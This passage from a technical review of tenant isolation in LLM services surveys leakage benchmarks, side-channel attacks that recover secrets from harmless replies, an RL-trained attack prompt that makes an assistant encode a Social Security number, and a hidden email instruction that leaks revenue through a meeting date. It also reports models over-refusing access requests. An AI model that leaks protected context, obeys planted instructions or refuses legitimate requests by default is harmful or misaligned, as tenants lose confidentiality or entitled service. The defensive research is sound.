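It is less clear what kind of mistake increased. For long policies, Klisura and colleagues report that the two-model design had a recall of 0.974, meaning it missed 2.6% of forbidden requests, but also that it wrongly permitted 33% of them. These figures can't both be right. They would be consistent if recall had been calculated with permission as the positive decision, or if the 33% were legitimate requests that the system wrongly refused. The first would be a serious failure of isolation, and the second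 mostly an inconvenience. The fine-tuned model's results for long policies are also inconsistent, because the reported precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.46, not 0.55. The decline with length appears in all three designs and is probably real, but the exact leak rates are doubtful.

Klisura and colleagues also tried the second check on OrgAccess, an existing benchmark of requests inside an organisation. For each request, a model is given the user's permissions and must grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. Easy requests involve one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29 on easy requests, 0.23 on medium and 0.20 on hard when it answered in one step, and 0.38, 0.29 and 0.25 with the check.

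These low scores reflect refusals more than leaks. On medium and hard requests, the one-step model never correctly granted full access, so its F1 for that category was zero. It tended to refuse when the rules became complicated. A model that refuses by default leaks little, but a firm would soon stop using it. Klisura and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the same benchmark, even GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, struggled when several rules interacted.

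### When the policy is only a label

Jayaraman and colleagues tested a much simpler form of prompt conditioning as a baseline for their system of separate adapters. The private data was in the model's weights, not in its context. They divided five datasets into security domains (sets of records that all require the same access rights) and trained one adapter on all the domains in each dataset. Each training example and each later request began with a short prefix such as "use domain 1". If the prefix had worked, a request marked for one domain would have drawn only on what the model had learned from that domain.

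The prefix had almost no effect. Jayaraman and colleagues ran membership inference attacks to see whether the model treated records from the named domain differently from records in other domains. In this test a high AUC is good, because it means the prefix has separated the two groups. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.59 for every dataset, attack and model, little better than guessing. Answer quality was also nearly the same whether or not the prefix named the right domain.

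They attribute this to the prefixes differing by only one or two tokens, a difference the model learned to ignore. They did not try other wordings. The result is strong evidence against relying on a bare label, at least with models of 7 or 8 billion weights, but a detailed policy like the one Klisura and colleagues used gives a model much more information.

### Leaving the model to judge what is relevant

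Many products have no written policy, and the operator relies on the model's judgment of what is appropriate. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested this judgment in assistants that remember facts about their users. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts about matters such as health, money and relationships. They listed all of a person's facts in the prompt as memories and asked the model to write a message for some purpose, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. The model had to mention what the landlord needed to know and leave out everything else.

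This test requires the model to hold private information in context and keep it from a particular reader, as tenant isolation does. It is not quite a test of tenant isolation, because all the facts belong to the user the assistant serves.

Mireshghallah and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label which facts were appropriate from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then measured violations, the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in five attempts at each task to someone who should not have received them. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that the model included.

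| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The model sometimes leaked facts on subjects irrelevant to the recipient. It told a landlord the date the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and it told an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus. More often, it chose the right subject but gave too much detail. When writing to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it should not have received. In these cases, as with the salary query, part of the information was allowed.

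Violations grew with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when it attempted each of the 40 tasks five times. Some of this growth comes from the measure, which permanently counts a fact as leaked after one disclosure. That is the right way to count for tenants, because a single disclosure would give Firm B the $410 million ceiling.

Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 three prompts that put increasing emphasis on privacy. The stricter prompts reduced violations, but GPT-5's messages also left out more of the facts the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before it answered was more promising. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, the reasoning version committed fewer violations and its messages were about as complete.

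GPT-5 supplied the benchmark's labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also objects that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that a large share of the released labels are empty, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models discussed so far were old by late 2026, and some were small even when new. Stronger models do better in tests, but the improvement is much smaller than their gains in other areas might suggest.

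*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential information but withhold sensitive details it had found along the way. Violation rates for the leading models tested ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. Models that did the task better often violated privacy more.

*GateMem* (2026) comes closer to the problem of tenants. It simulates an assistant that many people share in a hospital, an office, a school or a household. Each person tells the assistant things over a couple of hundred turns, and the test then asks questions on behalf of people with different rights. The model knows who is asking and what the policy is. In the simplest version, the entire history is in its context. The figures below are the percentage of forbidden requests that the model handled wrongly in that version:

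| Model | Hospital | Office | School | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 32.2 | 15.6 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.9 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 17.9 |

GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4o-mini in the hospital and the school, but it still mishandled a third of the forbidden requests in the office, the setting most like a law firm. The figures somewhat overstate leaks, because they include any reply that neither refused nor withheld something, even if it revealed nothing. In the hospital, GPT-4o-mini made fewer errors on direct requests for forbidden data than on indirect ones, such as questions whose answers would let the user infer a protected fact.

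Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In some of the tests, the model controlled access to a resource such as a salary database, and some simulated users lied about their authority. They found that privacy violations increased as the conversation went on, so a model's refusal of the first request is weak evidence that it will refuse the tenth.

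Srivastav and colleagues required models to adjust the amount of detail to the user's role rather than simply refuse. An analyst might learn that revenue was rising, for example, while an executive also learned the profit target. Existing methods, including prompting, produced a suitable level of disclosure in 7–51% of cases, compared with 53–90% for a model the researchers trained for the purpose. Even the trained model's results assume that other software has reliably established the user's role and blocked attempts to change it through the prompt.

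### One stream of text

These failures share a structural cause. A database stores permissions apart from the data and checks them before it reads a row, and nothing a user types can alter them. A language model's context has no such separation. "Firm B may not see the bid memo", the memo itself, and "I'm a partner at Firm A, please send me the memo" all influence the next token through the same computation. Chat software inserts special markers to show where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins, but those markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

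Yang and colleagues also note that the usual chat format has one role for the operator's instructions and one for the user, but no separate roles for several users. The interfaces they tested had none either, so they had to put everyone's messages into a single user turn, with a name beside each. A model in this position can tell Firm A from Firm B only by these labels, which it reads much as it reads the rest of the text.

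Developers respond by training models to rank instructions by their source. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank any in a retrieved document. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures how well models follow such a ranking when instructions conflict. On its disclosure control tests, which are scored out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 78.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 95.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.0 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 99.3, but Grok 4.20 scored only 68.5.

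The best of these scores are high, and they suggest that a user can no longer override a strong model's instructions just by contradicting them. But they don't measure the effect of the training, because finished models differ in many other ways. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to test one model before and after it learned the ranking.

Ranking also solves only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 scored 95.5 here but mishandled a third of the forbidden office requests in *GateMem*. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that ranking helps when two instructions conflict, and often none do. If a lawyer at Firm B asks what a sensible bid would be, the question doesn't contradict the operator's policy. The model has to detect that a good answer would draw on Firm A's memo, which is data and has no rank. Ranking doesn't separate the two firms either, because both are users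 and their instructions have equal authority.

### What the graders count as a leak

The scores also depend on how disclosure is defined, and some definitions are narrow. Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed the grading model to count a fact as disclosed only if the message stated its entire value explicitly. An approximation such as "a little over four hundred million" would have passed as safe, so their violation rates are probably too low.

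Other graders catch more. Srivastav and colleagues penalised paraphrases and approximate figures. *GateMem* counts indirect confirmation of a secret as a leak. This mattered in one case, where a patient's relative asked whether a chart concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system labelled its reply as redacted but still said that the chart was about the infection.

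Klisura and colleagues graded only the decision to permit or deny, so they did not have to interpret prose. They caution that their findings may not carry over to tasks such as summaries and reports, where violations are subtler. Those tasks matter most to tenants. All these graders check what an answer openly says, so none would flag an answer that advised Firm B to bid $415 million because the model had read Firm A's memo. They would also pass a refusal whose wording varied with the figure in the memo.

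## Experiments on what a refusal still reveals

A model that refuses to state Firm A's ceiling may still word its other answers a little differently because the ceiling is in its context. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much an outsider can learn from such differences. They put a secret number in a model's context, told the model to keep it private, asked for something harmless, and tried to work out the number from the reply. A service has the same setup if it puts Firm A's memo in the context of Firm B's request and relies on an instruction to protect it.

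### How an attacker learns to read the answers

Fairoze and colleagues set up the attack as a game. A challenger picks a context that contains a secret. The attacker sends the model k requests and sees only the text of the replies, as any customer would. The attacker then guesses some fact about the secret, such as whether its first digit is 7.

Most of the work happens before the game starts. Anyone can buy access to the same model, so attackers can write contexts of their own, with secrets they already know, and record how the model's ordinary answers shift. These rehearsals give an estimate of P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to request p when the fact in question has the value b. During the game, the attacker chooses the b that gives the largest product

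P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

In the earlier example, the $415 million recommendation appears in 30% of answers if Firm A's ceiling is $410 million and in 5% if it is $380 million. Suppose a lawyer at Firm B knows these rates from rehearsals, asks the real service 20 times and gets the recommendation five times. That result is (0.30 / 0.05)⁵ × (0.70 / 0.95)¹⁵, or about 80, times as likely if the ceiling is $410 million as if it is $380 million, even though no single answer disclosed the ceiling.

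### Recovering secret numbers

The main experiment covered eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with random secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. For each model and length, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets. For each secret, they collected ten replies to each of 18 harmless requests, which ranged from lists of random numbers to recipes and sports results. They then fine-tuned a small language model, the decoder, to predict the digits from the replies, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the secrets. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

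The decoders recovered one-digit secrets perfectly from six of the eight models. These are the best results for two-digit secrets on five of them:

| Model | Digits recovered | Uncertainty left (of 6.64 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 |

The right-hand column shows channel entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the attack. For each digit, the decoder assigns a probability to every value from 0 to 9. If it gives the true digit a probability q, its penalty is −log₂ q bits. Channel entropy is this penalty summed over the two digits and averaged over the test secrets. It ranges from 0 bits for a decoder that is always right and fully confident to 2 × log₂ 10 = 6.64 bits for one that has learned nothing and gives every value a probability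 of 1/10.

The 0.54 bits left on Gemini 3.1 Pro correspond to a typical probability of 2^−0.54, or 69%, for the correct number. On Opus it is 24%. Even with probabilities this low, a decoder can pick the right number every time, as long as no other number gets a higher probability.

When the secret had four digits, fixed requests recovered all of it in 44% of tests on both Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An adaptive method recovered it in 82% of tests on Opus but only 23% on Gemini. This method guesses the first digit, asks for random numbers that begin with it, uses those to guess the second digit, and so on. With eight digits, the best attack on Gemini got 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance, and it always got the first digit. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing detectable when the secret had four or more digits.

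These figures are all best cases for the attacker, because Fairoze and colleagues chose the most revealing request for each model and length after seeing the results. An attacker who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The choice matters because requests for lists or grids of numbers produced most of the leakage. With two-digit secrets, open-ended and conversational requests leaked nothing the decoders could detect.

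Another test by Fairoze and colleagues suggests that ordinary requests are not always safe. They gave six of the models one-digit secrets and 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. They then deleted every digit from the replies and trained decoders on the length, style or meaning of the remaining text. On Opus, the decoder that used meaning identified the secret digit in 61% of 80 tests, against 10% by chance, and all six models leaked something in this way. Because the digits were deleted, the result can't be explained by the models copying the secret into their replies. It is unclear why these requests caused leaks when the earlier open-ended ones did not, though a secret with ten possible values takes less evidence to identify than one with a hundred.

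### What the attacker has to know

The adaptive attack on four-digit secrets takes 200,000 rehearsal requests, which would cost Firm B $4,994 on Opus or $11,441 on Gemini 3.1 Pro at August 2026 prices, too little to deter it. After paying once, Firm B could use the decoder against every service built on that model. Neither Firm A nor the service would notice the rehearsals, because Firm B would send them to the model's public interface.

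The other requirements are more restrictive. The attacker must know the secret's length, because each decoder produces a fixed number of digits, and the system prompt must single out a particular value to protect. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the decoder can't recover a secret if the prompt gives only a general instruction to be discreet, but the model must then judge for itself how to answer direct questions. They tested only random secrets, and they note that the structure of real ones could help or hinder an attack. A bid ceiling has a good deal of structure, since Firm B already knows roughly what the manufacturer is worth and so has far fewer than 10,000 candidates to consider.

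A real context also contains many other numbers. Fairoze and colleagues tested how this affects the recovery of two-digit secrets by adding unprotected numbers to the context and, in some versions, moving the secret into a file of notes about the user. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovery stayed between 54% and 62% in every version. When the secret was in the notes among many other numbers, recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Opus and from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4. A ceiling surrounded by other numbers in a long memo may therefore be much safer on some models than the headline results suggest.

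Attackers who have the model's weights can infer a secret without practice runs. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the context of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They then inserted candidate PINs into the same prompt, calculated how probable each one made the observed lists, and chose the PIN that made them most probable overall. They discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and the right PIN was among their top five guesses for 36.

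This is good independent support for the main finding, because different researchers used a different method and a different model. But the method worked much less well on two other small models, recovering one PIN out of six on Phi-3.5-Mini and none on OLMo-2-7B.

### Avoidance as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value that it has to protect. They define it as

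suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P_uniform

Here P(secret) is the share of the N-digit numbers in the model's replies that equal the secret, and P_uniform is 10^−N, the share expected if the model chose at random. A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as it would by chance.

Suppose the secret is 47 and an attacker collects 500 "random" two-digit numbers, from 00 to 99. The model never writes 47 and is equally likely to write any of the other 99. The chance that any one of those is missing by luck is (98/99)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so on average about 0.6 of them will be missing. The missing numbers are 47 and perhaps one or two others, and a random pick among them would be right about three times in four. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so the attacker needs the rehearsals to learn which gaps are normal.

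In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a secret word, told it to avoid anything associated with the word, and asked for a story. They did this with 15 words, and 10 or 11 of the stories were set in a lighthouse. When the secret word was "lighthouse", the story was set in a hospital waiting room.

However, avoiding one number can't explain the four-digit results. In the adaptive attack, the model lists 100 numbers at a time, and any such list omits at least 9,900 of the 10,000 possibilities, so the secret's absence is almost no evidence of what it is. The distortion must extend to other numbers that share digits with the secret, especially the leading digits, which were the easiest to recover. The suppression formula counts only exact matches and misses this wider effect.

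One piece of evidence for suppression is that when the context held unprotected numbers alongside the secret, the decoder recovered only the secret, and the others stayed at chance. Another is that the eight models ranked almost the same by suppression as by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. But that figure mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. The correlation was 0.50 among the three models this analysis counts as leaky, which are too few for the figure to be informative. Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

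Fairoze and colleagues also changed the wording of the instruction that protected a two-digit secret. The table shows the percentage of digits that the decoder recovered, where chance is 10%:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Strict rule, secret placed last | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Standard instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
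| One short sentence | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| Note in a file about the user | 4 | 8 | 66 |

A more forceful instruction made the secret easier to recover on Opus and GPT-5.4. It made no difference on Gemini, because that model avoided the secret almost completely under every wording. The decoder was trained only on replies to the standard instruction, so some of the low scores may reflect its failure to read replies to other prompts, even if those replies still carried information. But that can't explain why the formal policy, which was also new to the decoder, raised the scores on Opus and GPT-5.4. The test used only ten secrets, so the exact percentages are rough.

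Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. They tried to tell from a single list which of four PINs, or none, was in the context. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% with a plain instruction not to reveal the password, 50% when the prompt told the model to act as if there were no password, and 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks. The two studies used different models and different instructions, some of which asked the model to ignore the secret instead of stressing its importance. No wording stopped leakage on every model in either study, and an operator can't know whether a stricter prompt will reduce or increase leakage without testing it.

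Wording can't solve the problem, likely in part because a model has to represent a secret to avoid it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that a concept was easier to detect in Llama 3.1 8B's internal state when the prompt told the model to avoid it than when the prompt never mentioned it, even if the output avoided the word. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's internal state with 98% accuracy as the model began its list.

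### Do better models leak more?

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that leakage is a by-product of capability, which would mean it gets worse as models improve. Their evidence across the eight models is thin. It links a model's position in a public chatbot ranking to how repetitive its digits are, and removing either of two models from the sample makes the link statistically insignificant.

A better test follows one model through its training, as Fairoze and colleagues did with OLMo-3-32B-Think, whose developers have published versions from several stages. With two-digit secrets, channel entropy fell from 2.91 bits in the base model to 1.37 after the final stage. Training on example answers and training by trial and error on checkable problems both increased leakage, while training on preferred answers had no clear effect. But the base model already leaked more than half of the secret's 6.64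 bits, so later training added to an existing leak.

Holtzman and West compared models of different sizes. A second model read two stories written with different secret words and tried to match a given word to the right story. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights revealed nothing measurable, but accuracy reached 84% for one with 70 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Larger models pay closer attention to their instructions and write more varied text, and either could explain the increase. These results make it unlikely that better models alone will solve the problem, though GPT-5.4 was an exception to the trend, as even other models had trouble matching the secret words to its stories.

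### Secrets that shape ordinary writing

In their main experiment, Holtzman and West tested seven leading models and never found the secret word in a story. The guesser still picked the right story up to 79% of the time. With "lighthouse" as its secret, for example, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

When the researchers told the models to avoid all associations with the word, the guesser was right only 25% of the time on Opus and 9% on GPT-5.4. Scores that far below 50% also reveal the secret, because a reader who knows the pattern can choose the other story. The stricter instruction did help when the guesser had to name the word without any options, reducing correct guesses from 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction to 2 of 210.

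The secret leaks only if the model has enough freedom in what it writes. Holtzman and West found no leak in short jokes, because models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Bhardwaj and colleagues did no better than chance when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10. A service that only returns dates or contract numbers is therefore at less risk than one that drafts letters and advice, which is most of what law firms want from a model.

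Single words and random digits are artificial secrets, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal information. They took one invented person from the CIMemories benchmark, put a random selection of that person's memories in Opus's context, and gave Opus the benchmark's writing tasks. A classifier trained on Opus's writing then predicted from each message whether a particular memory had been in the context. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were not. The difference, 0.319, is its advantage over guessing. A judge model that checked the text for the memory had an advantage of only 0.058.

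In one case, the classifier correctly detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, although the message was about productivity at work and never mentioned the books. But when Fairoze and colleagues limited the classifier to the judge's false positive rate of 2.4%, it found just 14% of the memories, while the judge found 8%. The classifier would give an attacker useful hints but little certainty about any one memory. It detected only whether a memory was present, and all the tests involved a single profile.

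Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, used ten profiles, newer models and a reader with no special training. An assistant replied to routine messages, such as a hotel booking, with records in its context that pointed to a private fact about the user, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Another model saw only the reply and made three guesses about the sender. Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, and subtracted the rate at which the reader guessed it anyway when the records were absent. These are the results when the prompt told the assistant not to overshare:

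| Model | Fact stated | Fact inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The assistants revealed the private facts by being helpful. When asked to arrange a hotel room, one requested a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. More reasoning did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither did removing the name of the condition from the records. The mechanism differs from that of the number experiments because anyone can understand these clues. It is closer to that of the $415 million recommendation, since in both cases the model uses private information to give a better answer, and the answer reveals that it used it.

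### When the attacker gives the instructions

The attackers so far have sent only innocent requests, but a determined tenant can also send messages designed to make the model leak. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on a personal assistant whose context held a random nine-digit Social Security number among up to 256,000 tokens of other files. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write messages that made the assistant encode the number in an innocuous-looking feature of its reply. The attacker needed no rehearsals because it had chosen the feature in advance.

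Direct requests for the number never worked on either model. The attack recovered the first digit in 68 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 62 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A follow-up message then recovered the other eight digits, completing the number in 52 of the 70 trials on Opus (74%) and 29 of the 70 on Gemini (41%). The attack succeeded at least once at every context size.

Opus also wrote the number in plain digits in 69 of the 70 trials, which a simple output filter could have caught. Gemini never wrote it in plain digits. This experiment probably matters more than the passive ones for a service with rival tenants, because Firm B's lawyers can type any prompt they like.

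### Defences and audits

Few researchers have tested defences against this kind of leak. Fairoze and colleagues did not examine whether small random changes to the output would defeat their decoders. Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise to Qwen3-8B's choice of digits, and recovery fell from four PINs out of six to one, then to none with more noise. But they ran the noisy model at a lower numerical precision than the original, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from the noise. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell to chance and the decoy was detected instead, but this defence failed on Sonnet 4.6.

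Fairoze and colleagues propose training a model until its output no longer varies with the protected value. If the secret is a short number, a developer could train the model to write it exactly as often as any other number. They see no clear way to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list everything the output would have to be independent of.

Related research develops defences for the worked examples that operators often put in a prompt to show the model how to do a task, a practice known as in-context learning. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) audited several such defences in *ContextLeak*. In each trial they tossed a coin to decide whether to hide a canary, a distinctive invented record, among the examples. They then sent a request designed to make the reply depend on the canary, and used the reply to guess whether it was there. An accuracy of 50% means no leakage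 and 100% means complete leakage.

Two of the defences were instructions in the prompt, and a third used GPT-5 to check each reply and block leaks. The third stopped an ordinary attempt to make the model reveal its examples. The canary test fully bypassed all three on every model, because it needed only a small difference between two harmless-looking replies. Firm B could use the same approach to check for a clause it already suspects is in Firm A's files.

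Choi and colleagues also audited methods with differential privacy. A typical one divides the examples into groups, asks the model the same question once with each group, adds noise to the vote counts and returns the winning answer. One record can change only one vote, and the noise helps to hide that change. An audit turns its success rate into a minimum for the true ε, which for δ = 0 is

ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

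where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the auditor detects 80% of the canaries and raises a false alarm in 10% of the trials without one, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1.

Measured leakage rose with each method's guaranteed ε, as it should. The methods also reduced performance. On classification tasks, accuracy levelled off well below that of an unprotected model, however weak the privacy setting, and on free text a looser setting hardly improved the output. Choi and colleagues inspected the noisy result before the system turned it into a final answer, so a real user would usually learn less than they did.

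In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) reduced the computation these audits need by running the model a limited number of times and simulating the noise separately. They found two mistakes in existing designs. A standard formula for setting the noise adds too little when ε is large, and one method for generating text adds too little when all the examples are in a single group. In both cases the system leaked more than its stated guarantee allowed.

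Other defences try to keep information from the model that it does not need. Huang and colleagues suggest removing memories unnecessary for the task before the assistant starts writing. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a check that compares each reply with what the model would probably have written without its system prompt, but acknowledges that the only way to guarantee a prompt's perfect privacy is not to give it to the model.

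## Experiments with separated contexts, retrieval and memory

Context partitioning keeps a tenant's secret out of every input that the model processes for anyone else. Suppose Chen, who works across the ethical wall from Ana and Ben, asks the firm's assistant what manufacturers of this size usually sell for. A partitioned service handles the request in five steps:

1. The login system establishes that the request comes from Chen. The application attaches this identity itself, so nothing that Chen types can change it.
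2. The search software finds the documents and saved notes that Chen may read, and ranks only those.
3. The application builds a new input from the operator's instructions, Chen's question and the best passages.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The application discards the input. If it saves a note for later, it records Chen as the owner.

The bid memo never enters the input. As long as the weights and the serving software hold nothing from it either, the model can't state the ceiling, hint at it or conspicuously avoid it, and the decoders that recovered secret numbers from harmless replies couldn't recover it. But isolation now depends on the login system, the access lists, the search software and the memory software, and any of them can fail even when the model behaves correctly.

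### Checks around the model

Leakage depends heavily on when the software checks permissions. A common shortcut is to fetch the best matches from the whole index and then remove the forbidden ones. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, one study found that this exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of its baseline queries. The database can instead apply the access rule during the search, so that forbidden rows never leave it. In another study that the survey cites, this reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

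The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that leaks in 0.2% of queries would still have about a 14% chance of answering 1,000 queries without a leak (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). The better reason to trust the database is that it applies the same rule to every row, whatever the question.

Checking passages after the search can also work if the check covers every passage before the application builds the input. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which separate stores, a filter on ownership, and a check on the returned passages each blocked leaks from a pooled memory. But a late check can leave the user with very little. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), So, Liu and colleagues removed other people's notes after searching a pooled memory, which left 44 to 48 of 60 tasks with no notes.

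Some failures are ordinary programming mistakes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that correctly identified the agent making a request but checked only which tenant the agent belonged to before granting access. An agent could therefore read the records of other groups within the same tenant. In a law firm with this bug, Chen's assistant could read Ana's notes because both lawyers belong to the same tenant. After the developers fixed the bug, all 36 attempts to repeat the access failed.

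*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a mistake in step 5. Software that condensed conversations into short facts saved the time and place of Alice's meeting but left the owner field blank. The system treated a blank owner as permission for everyone. The developers found the bug before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. People make similar mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, notes that employees may put sensitive details in a document without realising the software will index it.

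Bugs like these are easier to fix than a model's tendency to reveal information indirectly through its wording, because an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. However, a single bug can expose whole documents in plain text, which indirect leaks rarely do.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested a complete system of this kind, which gives each department its own instance of the model on the organisation's own machines and destroys each conversation's context after use. The researchers ran 55 attack tests, including some with stolen credentials for the search database and some on a logging system that departments shared. The separation blocked 92% of them. In 72 further trials, they looked for data left after a session ended, for example on the user's device, on the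 server or in a cache. The deletion mechanism succeeded in 76.75%.

These percentages are very weak evidence of how safe a tenant would be. If the system blocked 51 of the 55 attacks, the whole number closest to the reported rate, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 82% to 98%. Even that interval assumes the attacks were a random sample of those a tenant will face, but the researchers who built the system also chose the attacks. Adding ten easy attacks that the system blocked would have raised the score to about 94% without making anyone safer. A real attacker who finds one method that works will also keep using it.

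Zhang and colleagues trace the remaining risk to misconfigured credentials and to logging and monitoring systems, which suggests that partitioning moves much of the risk from the model to the software around it. They also conclude that the design provides "complete session ephemerality", which is hard to reconcile with a deletion mechanism that failed in nearly a quarter of trials.

### Answers meant for several people

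The five steps assume that only the person who asks reads the answer. Bhatt and colleagues give an example where this is false. Alice asks her email assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, as it should, and finds only documents that Alice is allowed to read, but the reply goes to Bob, who might not be allowed to read them.

In their demonstration, Bob's email asks Alice to suggest a meeting date. It also contains an instruction, hidden from Alice, for the assistant to look up a project's revenue and choose a date that matches the figure. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. This is a worked example, so it shows that information can leak this way but not how often the attack would succeed.

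Bhatt and colleagues argue that existing defences can't reliably stop this. An input filter has trouble recognising the instruction as malicious because the request's legitimacy depends on who will receive the answer, and Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same information. An output filter finds only an ordinary date. Some agents fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, but the plan for drafting a reply already includes searching the mailbox.

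Their remedy is to retrieve only documents that every participant may read. In the earlier notation for noninterference, the assistant may search D_U, where U is now everyone who will see the output. If Bob copies in Charlie, the assistant has to check Charlie's permissions too. In a shared document, it has to check the permissions of everyone who can open it. Every participant must also be allowed to read the training data of any fine-tuned model the assistant uses, so if Bob is outside the company, the assistant will usually have to use a public model.

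The rule blocks much harmless work. For example, to suggest a day for the meeting, the assistant needs Alice's calendar, which Bob isn't allowed to read. Each additional recipient can only shrink the set of permitted documents. If five recipients could each read a random half of Alice's files, only about 3% of the files would be open to all five. Real permissions overlap much more than that, but an email to a mixed group could still leave the assistant with little beyond the earlier messages in the thread.

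Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if Alice gives explicit consent. An assistant that sends email by itself must leave out the restricted material. Consent helps only if the software shows Alice which documents the draft uses, because in the demonstration she read the draft, approved it and still leaked the figure. Frequent requests for approval also cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

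### Labels that follow the data

An agent may open a dozen documents and take several actions during one task, so a single check at the start isn't enough. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and combines the labels whenever the agent combines the data. Costa and colleagues built this into a Microsoft system called FIDES. For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. Anything the agent derives from two sources labelled S₁ and S₂ gets the label S₁ ∩ S₂, because only people cleared for both sources may read it. The agent may send data labelled S to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S.

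Suppose Ana asks an agent to write to her colleagues about the manufacturer, and the agent puts everything it reads into one context.

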